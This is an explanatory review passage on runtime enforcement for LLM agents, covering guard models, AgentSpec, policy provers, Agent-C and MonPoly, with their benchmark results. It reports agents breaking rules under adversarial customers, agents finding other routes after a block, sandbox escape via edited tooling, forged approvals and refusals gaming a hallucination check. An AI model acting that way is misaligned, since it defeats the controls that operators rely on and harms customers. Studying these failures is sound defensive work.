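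*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how guards affect task completion by agents that control a robot or a simulated body. The agent completed 62% of harmless tasks without a guard, but only 45% with EMBGuard, which read its plans as text and raised false alarms on 27% of the tasks. Llama Guard flagged 18% of harmless tasks when it checked plans. At the earlier perception stage, it flagged only 3%, and the agent completed 59%. Checking plans likely causes more false alarms because a detailed plan contains verbs that look dangerous out of context.

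### Where a guard model helps and where it doesn't

The best argument for guard models is that many policies depend on meaning. It is hard to write a formula for whether an email reveals a client's secret, or whether a deletion is part of the job the user asked for. A guard model can read the email and the request, and an operator can change the policy by editing a paragraph. In StepShield, a set of 847 text patterns caught 86% of the harmful runs but also flagged 78% of the clean ones, because the same commands occur in legitimate work. Those were generic security patterns, though, and rules written for one agent and its tools could do much better.

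Against this, a guard model gives no guarantee. *AgentTrust* notes that classifier guards are known to degrade on unfamiliar data and under simple evasion.

The guard may also fail in the same cases as the agent. If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs and the guard independently misses 5% of violations, one run in 2,000 contains a violation that the guard misses. If the same misleading text causes both errors, the figure could be as high as one in 100. The evaluations above don't measure this overlap, because their violations come from the user's identity or from a script, so the agent's mistake and the guard's never have a common cause. Jeffries's verifiers accepted wrong answers every time because the tool output was incomplete, which suggests that shared failures do occur.

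Guard models also struggle with rules about order. In *StepGuard*'s analysis of missed violations, 17.5% involved risks that build up over several steps. The hardest category in PASTABench was gaps in safety procedure, where the models stopped the agent in time and named the risk correctly in at most 33% of runs. A guard that receives one call at a time cannot check whether the user approved the action earlier, and a guard that receives the whole trace has to find the approval among dozens of other steps. An ordinary program could record the approval when it arrives and look it up before the call runs.

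## Written rules checked before each action: AgentSpec

AgentSpec is a small language for writing rules about an agent's actions. Ordinary code checks these rules while the agent runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and often receives money, so the payment is routine. But the user may later have a colleague called Bob, and the agent could pay the wrong one. A rule can allow payments to verified family members and make the agent ask the user about all other payments.

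### How a rule works

A rule consists of a trigger, predicates and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as the moment before the agent uses a certain tool. The predicates are yes-or-no functions, and the rule takes effect only if all of them return "true". The enforcement is what AgentSpec then does. A rule against destructive commands could look like this:

```
rule @confirm_deletion
trigger PythonREPL
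check is_destructive_cmd
enforce user_inspection
end
```

PythonREPL is the tool with which the agent runs Python code. The predicate is a short function that searches this code for commands such as `rm`, which deletes files. Suppose a user asks for more disk space, and the model proposes code that runs `rm -r /data/backups`:

1. AgentSpec intercepts the call inside LangChain, a widely used framework that runs the agent loop, before the code executes.
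2. The tool matches the trigger, so AgentSpec passes the code to the predicate.
3. The predicate finds `rm` and returns "true".
4. AgentSpec pauses the agent and asks the user. If the user approves, the code runs. If not, the task ends.

The developer could have chosen a different enforcement. With `stop`, AgentSpec ends the task without asking, which protects the backups but frees no space. With `invoke_action`, it runs an action the developer chose in advance, such as moving the folder to another drive. With `llm_self_examine`, it tells the model that the call broke a rule and has it plan another action, so the agent might delete temporary files instead.

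Making the agent reconsider gives it the best chance of finishing the task, but it also leaves the decision to a model again. Under the formal definition, the replacement action runs without being checked against the rules. Adding that check would be wise, because the model may find another way to delete the same folder. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), NVIDIA warns that agents can stray from their tasks when an action is blocked.

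AgentSpec can also evaluate rules after a tool returns and when the agent is about to finish. The final check can catch omissions, such as a deletion the agent never reported, and AgentSpec can then send the missing report.

The rule catches only what its predicate detects, so a predicate that searches for the `rm` command misses `shutil.rmtree`, a Python function that also deletes a whole folder. Wang and colleagues' rule about untrusted websites also inspects the text of the code, and they acknowledge that following the data through the program would be more accurate.

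### Results for code, household tasks and driving

For code, the researchers gave an agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent refused many of them and tried to run Python in 422 cases. By the published counts, AgentSpec flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The paper's headline figure is "over 90%". The rate rises to 91% if two categories are left out, in which the agent wrote programs without the flaw that the instruction asked for. Of the 31 programs that AgentSpec missed in the remaining categories, 22 involved side channels, which leak information indirectly, for example through how long a program takes to run.

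The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless, so about one alert in six was a false alarm. The rate in everyday programming could be higher or lower, because every instruction in the test was risky by design.

The household tests used an agent that controls a robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of hazardous tasks (such as pouring water onto a laptop), depending on the category. With AgentSpec, it carried out none in any of the ten categories. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.6% to 54.3%. Twelve rules covered 250 hazardous scenarios. One of them covered 96 by forbidding the agent to pour liquid onto anything except listed objects that may get wet, such as houseplants.

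In the driving tests, AgentSpec prevented violations in all eight scenarios, which included running a red light and speeding in fog. One rule applies when the vehicle ahead is less than 10 metres away, and sets the distances for following, yielding and overtaking to 10, 15 and 20 metres. This success is mostly due to FixDrive, an earlier project that supplied both the scenarios and the rules. The vehicle was driven by Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, rather than by a language model that calls tools. The tests therefore show that AgentSpec can express traffic rules, but they add little evidence about language-model agents.

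In the code tests, too, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. This is a fair test of whether AgentSpec can express and enforce a rule, but it doesn't measure how many dangers a developer would fail to foresee.

The checks take almost no time. Evaluating the predicates took 2.8 milliseconds on average for the code agent, whose runs lasted 25.4 seconds, and 1.1 milliseconds for the household agent, whose runs lasted 9.8 seconds. These figures exclude the time it takes for a user to answer or a model to re-evaluate the action, which can easily be more than a thousand times as long as the check.

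### Rules written by a language model

Wang and colleagues also had o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, write the rules. They gave it three sample rules and a description of the agent and its tools. For code and household tasks, they also gave it a tenth of the risky scenarios as examples and tested its rules on the rest.

For code, the rules caught 87% of the risky cases. Some were missed because o1 had stuck too closely to its examples. For instance, a rule to protect configuration files might cover only the files and folders named in the examples and miss others in the same directory.

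The household rules had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71.0%, so nearly everything they blocked was hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazards. A table in the paper presents 95.6% as the share of hazards stopped, which contradicts the recall. One rule missed the hazard of heating a kettle full of wine. Another banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water the plants.

o1 wrote the driving rules without being given examples, and they prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. Two of the three failures were in the scenarios with traffic lights. In the third, the rule applied the speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane. One of the successful rules made the car stop abruptly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, which passed the test but could be dangerous for the car behind.

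Newer models probably write better rules. In Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), Marc Brooker of Amazon Web Services (AWS) says that the best coding agents already write policies well in Dogwood, the company's policy language. However, Brooker is judging his own company's product. o1 also made mistakes that a quick reading can miss.

### Proving that a new policy allows nothing extra

A person can read a dozen rules, but an agent that works for days may repeatedly need new permissions. In *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, Watson (2026) argues that human review of permissions stops working at this scale. Watson writes about the policy prover in OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents in isolated environments.

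OpenShell checks each outgoing request against a policy. According to NVIDIA, it can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. The prover examines the policy itself before the agent uses it. It turns the permissions into formulas and passes them to Z3, an SMT solver.

A small example shows how such a proof works. An agent may read files in the public reports folder of a company's server. A request consists of an operation m and a path p, and the old policy is

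Old(m, p): m = read, and p begins with "/reports/public/".

Someone proposes a new version:

New(m, p): m = read, and p begins with "/reports/public".

The new policy is safe to adopt if every request it allows was already allowed under the old one. The solver looks for a counterexample, a request that satisfies

New(m, p) ∧ ¬Old(m, p).

Both policies require m = read, so they can differ only in the path. The solver looks for a path that begins with "/reports/public" but not with "/reports/public/", and it can return "/reports/public-drafts/merger.txt". A reviewer could easily overlook the missing slash, which gives the agent access to a second folder.

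Now suppose the proposed policy allows only paths that begin with "/reports/public/2026/". Any such path also begins with "/reports/public/", so no request can satisfy the new policy and violate the old one. The solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. This proves containment for every possible path, including paths to files that don't exist yet, whereas testing could cover only some of them.

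Real policies are harder to read because their parts interact. *Policy Prover*, a third-party guide to the tool, describes a read-only file system in which one attached folder is writable. It also describes a list of allowed destinations that a wildcard in the port numbers makes far too permissive. Each line can look harmless by itself, so the solver has to evaluate the policy as a whole.

NVIDIA tested the wider system in twelve sessions totaling nine hours, during which agents tried to get write access to a protected code repository. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that an AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect. This is good evidence for adding a second check after a model's approval. It is weaker evidence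 for the proof in particular, since a simple validity check might also have rejected a malformed proposal. The article does not report how many legitimate requests the system refused.

AWS used this kind of reasoning for cloud permissions before applying it to agents. Its IAM Access Analyzer determines who can reach a customer's resources, and S3 Block Public Access checks whether a storage folder is open to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). Watson presents the work on agents as the same problem in a new setting. In August 2026, Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a similar tool, also based on Z3, for policies in the company's Common Expression Language. Google is concerned that an agent may write a policy that passes all the existing tests but fails on other inputs.

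### What the containment proof leaves out

A containment proof compares two policies, so it can't correct a mistake that both contain. If the old policy wrongly let the agent read salaries, a new one that does the same will pass. A company can instead compare each proposal with a fixed upper limit, but someone has to set that limit correctly.

The formulas also describe requests, not their consequences. On some systems, reading a message removes it from a queue, so a permission that the formula treats as "read" in effect lets the agent delete it. Combining permissions can be dangerous too, since an agent allowed to read confidential files and post to a public forum can leak the files without exceeding either permission. The prover can search for such leaks if someone has written the query and modelled the services involved. *OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP) roadmap*, by a developer who posts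 as zredlined, lists this search among the tool's first features and reasoning across several agents among the planned extensions.

Finally, the policy may be correct while the program that enforces it has a bug. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove that the enforcing software keeps to the policy whatever action the model produces. Their guarantee doesn't depend on the model's training or goals, which makes it attractive for agents that nobody fully understands. It covers only rules that can be stated in terms of the events, arguments and state in their model of the software.

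### Policy layers in agent products

Several major companies released or described policy layers for their agents in 2026. Most of them control access to files and networks and aren't designed to express a company's business rules.

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the permission profiles of Codex, its coding agent. One built-in profile blocks network access and lets commands change files in the project folder, but protects certain settings. Commands can still read most other files on the computer, because compilers and similar tools need them. OpenAI acknowledges that this may expose files with passwords or access keys.

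*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a similar decision at Microsoft for Azure SRE Agent, which helps run cloud systems. Human review limited what the agent could do alone, and permanent credentials increased the risk, so the team moved control out of the model and into the software around it. NVIDIA's OpenShell also runs its checks outside the agent's process and denies permissions by default.

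AWS released three tools that check more than access to a folder or website. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) reports that Trusted Remote Execution (Rex), released in May, runs scripts and checks every file, network and process operation against a policy before it reaches the operating system. Strands Box, released in October, applies rules to shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic. Greenlight, released in December, helps companies write such rules with a language model and uses automated reasoning to find conflicts among them. Before a team accepts a new rule, it can see which recorded calls the rule would have blocked, which gives an early indication of how many tasks agents would fail to complete because of the rule.

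The AWS tools are the most similar to AgentSpec, but they are less mature than the access controls. Strands Box is a developer preview that runs only on recent Macs, and Greenlight is also a preview. Delta Air Lines and the mortgage-technology company LoanLogics say they want to use Greenlight to check whether agents follow their policies. The reports on these products contain no measurements of conformance or utility, so AgentSpec's figures remain better evidence of what written rules can do.

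### Gaps, conflicts and hidden effects

AgentSpec allows any action that its rules don't block. If a developer writes rules for payments and deletions but forgets email, the agent can send any email. Greenlight, Strands Box and OpenShell do the opposite and deny any action that no rule permits. If a developer forgets a permission in one of these systems, legitimate work stops, and a user will soon notice and report it. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports that Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, consider denying tool calls by default the most important design pattern for secure agents.

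Rules can also conflict. Suppose one AgentSpec rule stops every transfer above $1,000, and another makes the agent ask the user about transfers to suppliers. A $2,000 transfer to a supplier activates both. By its formal definition, AgentSpec enforces every activated rule but sets no priority among them, so the result may depend on their order. IronCurtain, an experimental tool by the security engineer Niels Provos, resolves such conflicts by evaluating each argument of a call separately and applying the most restrictive result, as Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026) explains.

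A tool call may also reveal little about what it will do. When an agent runs a script called `cleanup.py`, a predicate that receives only the command cannot determine which files the script deletes. Rex avoids this problem by checking each operation as the script runs. It also reduces the risk that something replaces a file after a program approves its path but before the operation takes place. Where possible, Rex uses the file it has already checked instead of looking up the path again.

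Even a check on every operation can miss harm that happens later and elsewhere. OpenAI gives an example from Codex in which the agent has permission to change files in the project folder and inserts malicious code into a local copy of Prettier, a program that formats source code. The edit is allowed, but if the user's editor runs Prettier whenever the user saves a file, the malicious code runs outside the sandbox, without its restrictions.

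### Rules that need the history of a run

A limit of $100 per payment doesn't stop an agent from making 50 payments of $100. To enforce a daily limit, the checker has to keep a record of earlier payments. Other common rules depend on order. In one of Brooker's examples, an agent may publish code only after the tests have passed.

AgentSpec's predicates can receive the whole trace, so a rule can depend on earlier steps. The household rule about pouring appears to need this, because the "pour" step in the published example doesn't include the target, a laptop that the agent found one step earlier. But the language has no terms for "before", "after" or "at most three times". A developer has to program this logic in Python for each predicate, where a reviewer who reads only the rule won't see it.

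Strands Box has a shared record of events for this purpose. A rule can block network requests after the agent has read customer data, whether through a shell command or a Python script. Another example rule limits an agent to three posts on the messaging service Slack in ten minutes. A fourth attempt fails with an error that names the rule, so the agent can wait and try again. *Tether* (2026) presents a policy engine that also tracks state and has a machine-checked proof.

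More memory requires more software that has to work correctly. Brooker concedes that Strands Box contains complex code that users must trust, and that a bug in it could let an agent bypass the policy. The record can also be incomplete by design. If a user gives the agent direct access to a folder, the operating system controls that access, and the policy engine gets no record of what the agent reads there. The agent could then read customer data from the folder and upload it without triggering the rule against uploading after such a read.

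## Rules about the order of actions: Agent-C

An agent in an online shop calls `get_order_details` with the order number #W4316152. This call is routine if the customer has confirmed their identity and owns the order, but otherwise it could show a stranger what somebody else bought. The call looks the same in both cases, so a checker needs the earlier steps of the run to tell whether the customer confirmed their identity, and the shop's database to tell whether they own the order.

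Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C to enforce rules about the order of an agent's actions. Its rule language has terms for order, whereas AgentSpec requires developers to program such checks in Python predicates. An SMT solver checks each proposed tool call against the rules before the call runs.

### The rule language

Agent-C records each step of a run as an event with four parts: the tool, its arguments, the relevant state of the database just before the call, and the tool's output. Most rules use one of four terms, where P and Q are tools and φ is a condition:

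- **Before(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂):** whenever the agent calls P and φ₁ holds, it must already have called Q in a way that satisfies φ₂.
- **After(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂):** whenever the agent calls P and φ₁ holds, it must call Q at some later step in a way that satisfies φ₂.
- **Forall(P, φ):** every call of P satisfies φ. A rule could require, for example, that the agent never deletes the folder "/root".
- **Exists(P, φ):** the run contains at least one call of P that satisfies φ.

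A fifth term, Seq, requires a call to P and a later call to Q. Developers can join rules with "and", "or" and "not".

A condition can refer to the outputs of earlier calls. It can also refer to the state of the database, through small read-only functions that each tool's developer supplies. For example, the shop's policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The trace may not show how the customer paid, so one of these functions looks it up.

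### From the rule to a blocked call

Kamath and colleagues took their policies from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that the Princeton study also used. The retail policy requires the agent to find the customer's user ID, by email or by name and ZIP code, before it does anything else. In a slightly shortened form, the rule for a lookup by name is:

```
before(
  get_order_details(order_id = o), True,
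  f: find_user_id_by_name_zip(...),
  output(f) != "Error: user not found"
    && state(order_belongs_to(o)) == output(f)
)
```

Agent-C translates this into first-order logic, the logic of "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃):

∀t: tool(t) = get_order_details ⇒ ∃t′ < t: tool(t′) = find_user_id_by_name_zip ∧ output(t′) ≠ error ∧ owner(t) = output(t′).

Here owner(t) is the user ID of whoever owns the order that the agent requests at step t. To also allow a lookup by email, the developer joins a second formula to the first with "or".

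In one test, a simulated customer, Aarav Anderson, wanted to exchange two tea kettles from order #W4316152. The agent, which ran on the open model Qwen3-8B, proposed `get_order_details` as its first tool call. The check then works as follows:

1. Agent-C looks up the owner of the order in the database.
2. It adds the proposed call to the trace. The agent has made no other tool calls, so this becomes step 0.
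3. It gives the solver the formula Ψ ∧ ⟦τ :: c⟧. Ψ stands for all the rules, and ⟦τ :: c⟧ describes the trace τ with the proposed call c at the end. Later steps remain open, so the solver can choose them freely.
4. The rule requires a lookup before step 0. No such step exists, and nothing the agent does later can create one. The formula is unsatisfiable, and Agent-C discards the call.

On its next turn, the model looked up the customer by name and ZIP code. A request for the order would now follow a successful lookup, and the owner matched, so the formula was satisfiable. The agent then completed the exchange without a violation. Kamath and colleagues ran the same task with DynaGuard, a guard model that judges calls against a policy in plain English. The agent in that run read the order without identifying the customer and disclosed what it found.

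The solver checks only that at least one continuation of the run would obey the rules. Requiring every continuation to obey them would be too strict, because an agent can nearly always break a rule later.

The solver can also reject a call that doesn't itself break a rule. Suppose one rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, and another forbids it from closing "ledger.txt". Opening "ledger.txt" violates neither rule yet, but no later actions could satisfy both, so Agent-C would block the call. A checker that tested each rule separately would allow it.

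### How Agent-C obtains another call

Agent-C gets a new call from the model in one of two ways, depending on whether it can read the model's probabilities. A language model writes a tool call in small pieces of text, called tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. With an open-weight model, which developers can run on their own machines, Agent-C can read these probabilities and control the generation directly.

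The model first generates the name of the tool and then the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, Agent-C goes back to the start of that argument and has the model generate it again. Once the call is complete, Agent-C consults the database and runs the solver. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C goes back to the tool's name and samples again, with a penalty that makes the same violation less likely. The model doesn't have to process the conversation again. (The abstract describes the solver as working during generation, but in the published algorithm it runs only once all the arguments are there.)

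Companies that sell access to closed models such as GPT-5 don't reveal the probabilities of all tokens. With these models, Agent-C waits for the whole call and checks it. If the call fails the check, Agent-C discards it and sends the model the entire prompt again. With either kind of model, Agent-C gives up after a set number of attempts and adds an error message with possible reasons to the trace. The model can use this message on its next turn.

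Kamath and colleagues compared backtracking with repeated prompting on Qwen3-8B, and both gave 100% conformance. In the retail tasks, the agent completed 42.1% with backtracking and 36.5% with repeated prompting, and it used about 40% fewer output tokens with backtracking. With repeated prompting, users of closed models therefore get the same guarantee, but they pay more and probably complete fewer tasks.

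### What the proof guarantees

A trace complies with the rules if at least one continuation would satisfy all of them. The central theorem is that if a trace complies and Agent-C returns a tool call, the trace with that call added also complies. A second theorem is that every run Agent-C marks as safely finished has complied at every step.

Both theorems hold regardless of the model's quality or intentions. A model manipulated by a malicious customer can propose any call, and Agent-C will discard the ones that break the rules. The solver has a time limit of two minutes, and Agent-C accepts a call only if the solver finds the formula satisfiable. A timeout can therefore block a legitimate action, but it can't let a forbidden one through.

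The guarantee does depend on several assumptions:

- The functions that read the database return correct values, and no other process changes the data. A real shop has many processes at work. If a warehouse ships an order just after Agent-C has found it "pending", the agent may cancel an order that is already on its way.
- Every action goes through Agent-C, and the translation into logic and the solver are free of bugs.
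- The rules don't contradict each other. If they do, no trace can comply, and Agent-C blocks everything.

The theorems cover tool calls, not the text the agent writes to the customer. The retail policy also forbids the agent from making up information, and no rule about the order of calls can enforce that. An agent under Agent-C could still tell a customer that a refund had gone through when it had not.

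### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

Computer scientists have studied programs like Agent-C for decades. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule, and proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

The proof starts from three constraints on a monitor. A monitor observes one run, so it can enforce only rules that a single run satisfies or violates by itself. It can't see future steps, and the run could end at any moment, so it can't allow a violation in the hope that a later step will repair it. It also has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. The rules that meet these constraints are exactly those whose violation occurs at a definite step.

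Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor for this rule needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state and no longer allows sending. Basin et al. (2012) point out that rules about what a program may do given what it did earlier belong to the same class. "Authenticate before reading an order" is one of these rules.

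The theorem sets an upper limit on what a monitor can enforce, and some safety properties are also unenforceable. For example, a monitor can't stop time, so it can't always prevent a deadline from passing.

Agent-C can therefore fully enforce Before rules, but with After rules it can only reject the run at the end. When the model writes its final answer, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and runs the solver again. If the agent opened a file and never closed it, the formula is unsatisfiable, and Agent-C ends the run with an error but leaves the file open.

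A monitor that can suppress and insert actions can enforce more rules than one that can only stop a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proved that such a monitor can enforce every reasonable safety property and some rules that are not safety properties. For example, it could hold back a payment until the program issues a receipt, then release both. This is harder with an agent, which usually needs the result of the payment before it chooses its next step. The monitor would have to give the agent a provisional result, and the agent might act on it.

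Ligatti and colleagues also say that a good monitor should be sound, so that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, so that it leaves behaviour that already obeys the rule unchanged. Even a monitor that blocks everything is sound, so the theorems about Agent-C, which establish soundness, don't show how much useful work an agent still does under it. Only tests can show that.

### Results on τ-bench

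Kamath and colleagues used all 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each domain, in which a simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids, such as cancelling another person's flight. They define utility as the share of tasks that the agent completed without a violation.

Across all the tasks and three open-weight Qwen3 models, conformance averaged 37.79% without a guard, 73.8% with DynaGuard, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. The table shows results on the ordinary tasks for Qwen3-32B, the largest of the three models.

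| Guard | Retail: conformance | Retail: safe success | Airline: conformance | Airline: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

DynaGuard doubled conformance in the retail tasks, but the agent completed less than half as many tasks as it did without a guard. In the tea kettle run, DynaGuard rejected many calls but still allowed the forbidden one.

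Agent-C's perfect conformance mainly confirms that the software works as proved, since a program that blocks every violation of a rule should score 100% on that rule. The safe success rate is more informative because it could easily have fallen. On the retail tasks it was far higher with Agent-C than with any other guard, but on the airline tasks AgentSpec did slightly better with this model.

The comparison with AgentSpec also depends on who wrote the rules. Kamath and colleagues translated the policies into AgentSpec themselves, and they attribute its failures partly to its lack of access to the tools' state. In one retail run, AgentSpec let an authenticated customer's agent request an order that belonged to someone else. But a developer could probably have written a database lookup into one of AgentSpec's predicates, so the 82% may reflect this set of rules more than a limit of the system.

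Agent-C raised the conformance of the closed models from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. These averages combine ordinary and adversarial tasks. Without a guard, Claude followed the rules in 93.0% of ordinary retail tasks but in only 4 of the 17 adversarial ones, and it carried out the harmful action in 5 of those 17. In one adversarial task, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, and Claude tried to send it there even though its prompt contained the rule against this. With Agent-C, neither model took any of the harmful actions the tests checked for.

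The preprint and the later conference version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* give different utility figures in their abstracts. The preprint's abstract reports an increase from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, which doesn't match the detailed results in the same paper. The conference abstract reports 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5, which does match those results. By the conference figures, each model gained about three percentage points, or roughly five tasks out of 165.

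Preventing violations also did little to improve results on the airline tasks. Without a guard, Claude broke a rule in 30% of them. Agent-C stopped all of these violations, but safe success rose only from 42.0% to 43.5%. Some of the tasks may have been impossible to pass, since the set includes the 24 that the Princeton researchers left out because of errors.

### Overhead

With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average under Agent-C, 44% longer than the 333 seconds without a guard. The average was 409 seconds with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard. For the two smaller models, the time roughly doubled under Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues don't separate the solver's time from the time the model spends on new attempts, and some of the difference may come from agents getting further into a task. Memory use hardly changed under Agent-C, whereas DynaGuard needed about 14 gigabytes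 more because it runs a second model.

### Where the rules miss the policy

The proof covers the formal rules, and some of the published ones are weaker than the policies they represent. The retail policy requires the customer's explicit approval before the agent cancels or changes an order. To represent this, the researchers added a tool, `action_confirmed`, which records the approval in the trace, and the rule requires a call to this tool before the cancellation. But the agent makes this call itself, and the published rule doesn't check it against what the customer wrote. An agent that hallucinates the customer's approval can therefore record it, cancel the order and still satisfy the rule.

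The refund rule has a smaller gap. The policy allows refunds to an existing gift card, but the formula accepts any payment method whose ID contains "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so the refund tool or another rule would have to do that.

Rules that use Before are also easy to combine wrongly. Suppose a developer wants an agent to run the tests and then get a review before it publishes code. If the developer writes one rule that requires a review before publishing and another that requires tests before a review, the second rule will apply to every review, even of documents that nobody intends to publish. Kamath and colleagues discuss this problem in general terms and offer Seq for cases where a sequence simply has to occur.

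Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules from the policy, given one example. With these rules, Qwen3-8B scored 100% conformance and 42.1% safe success on the ordinary retail tasks, the same as with the handwritten rules. They conclude that a language model can write the rules for people who don't know the rule language.

Their published example suggests more caution. The handwritten rule for reading a customer's profile requires the requested user ID to match the one from the lookup. Claude's version requires a successful lookup but accepts any user ID, so an identified customer could apparently have the agent open somebody else's profile. The researchers describe both versions as correct. The test was unlikely to reveal the difference, because customers in the ordinary tasks have little reason to request another person's data. Running the adversarial tasks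 with the generated rules would be a much better test.

### AgentLTL: measuring, enforcing and training with the same rules

Agent-C gives a yes-or-no verdict on each call. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use rules about order to calculate a score as well. Each rule κ has a weight w, and the score for a run is

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules).

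In one task, the rule weights add up to 46.5. An agent that violates only one rule, about the overall sequence and with a weight of 4, scores 1 − 4/46.5 ≈ 0.91. A developer can use the same rules to score a finished run, block calls while the agent works, and provide a reward in training, so there is no need to keep three versions of a procedure consistent.

The benchmark has 12 types of procedure, such as loops and branches, with up to 50 required tool calls. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like `tool_a`, so a model can't guess the procedure from the names. Without any enforcement, all seven models tested did worst on the overall sequence of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but met only 15% of the sequence requirements. In this benchmark, the answer was often right even when the order was wrong. But in a hospital, an agent that recommends the right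 drug without the required check for dangerous interactions has still made a serious mistake.

Elkoussy and Perez then tried two forms of enforcement. Under block-and-warn, the software blocks a violating call and sends the model a warning. If the model immediately repeats the identical call, the software treats this as a deliberate decision and lets it run. Under soft-block, the call stays blocked even if the model repeats it, and the run ends after three violations of the same rule.

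| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn raised the scores of five of the seven models, and the average score across all seven rose by nine points out of 100. However, it raised the share of correct answers by only about two points. Three models scored lower with soft-block than without enforcement. These scores reward an agent for completing a procedure, so a run that ends early loses points for everything it didn't do. Elkoussy and Perez warn that in real use, ending a run mid-transaction may also leave a system in an inconsistent state.

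The training experiment used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with 300 simpler tasks. Half of the reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from the correct answer and a quarter from similarity to a reference trace. On two types of procedure that the model had not trained on, its compliance score rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and correct answers rose from 8% to 46%. When the tools had unfamiliar names, correct answers rose from 23% to 62%. On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, because the untrained model often kept calling tools without making progress.

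Training thus improved the answers far more than block-and-warn did, but the two experiments used different models, and a 4-billion-parameter model that starts at 8% has a lot of room to improve. The reward also included the correct answer and the reference trace, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the compliance score. On the full benchmark, the trained model scored only 0.775 for compliance and solved none of the tasks that combine nested loops with branches. Training makes violations rarer, but a developer who can't tolerate a particular violation still has to block it when the agent proposes the call.

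The rule language can also express a check for hallucination. In a separate test, three models with file-reading tools answered questions about where functions and classes are defined in public software projects. The rule required every file path, identifier and number in the answer to appear in some tool result. About half of the two larger models' answers were correct, but almost none of those correct answers satisfied the rule, which suggests that the models relied on memory. With a stricter prompt to answer only from the files or decline, more runs satisfied the rule. For the larger models, however, most of the increase came from refusals, which pass automatically because they contain no paths, identifiers or numbers to check.

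## What a monitor can see in recorded runs: the MonPoly study

A company that keeps traces of its agents' work can check them later without running the agents again. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, did this with thousands of agent runs that other researchers had recorded and published. They used MonPoly, an existing tool that checks event logs against written rules. Its developers had already used it with Google on logs of more than 26 billion events (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017, *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*). MonPoly handled the agent runs easily, but the recordings lacked most of the information needed to check rules about an agent's history.

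### Metric first-order temporal logic

MonPoly's rules are formulas in metric first-order temporal logic. A rule against unapproved deletions looks like this:

□ ∀o. (destructive(o) → ⧫ approved(o)).

The box □ is another way to write G, and ⧫ means "now or at some earlier step". The formula means that whenever the agent does something destructive to an object, someone must already have approved that action for that object. The logic is temporal because of □ and ⧫, and first-order because ∀ lets a rule track individual objects, so that approval to delete one folder doesn't cover another.

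"Metric" means that a rule can also measure time. This version gives each approval a life of 24 hours:

□ ∀o. (destructive(o) → ⧫[0,24h] approved(o)).

Suppose a user approves the deletion of an old backup on Monday morning. Both rules allow the agent to delete it that afternoon. On Wednesday, only the first rule still allows it.

To find violations, MonPoly looks for the opposite of the rule:

destructive(o) ∧ ¬⧫[0,24h] approved(o).

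At each point in the log, it lists every o that satisfies this formula, so an alarm also names the object concerned.

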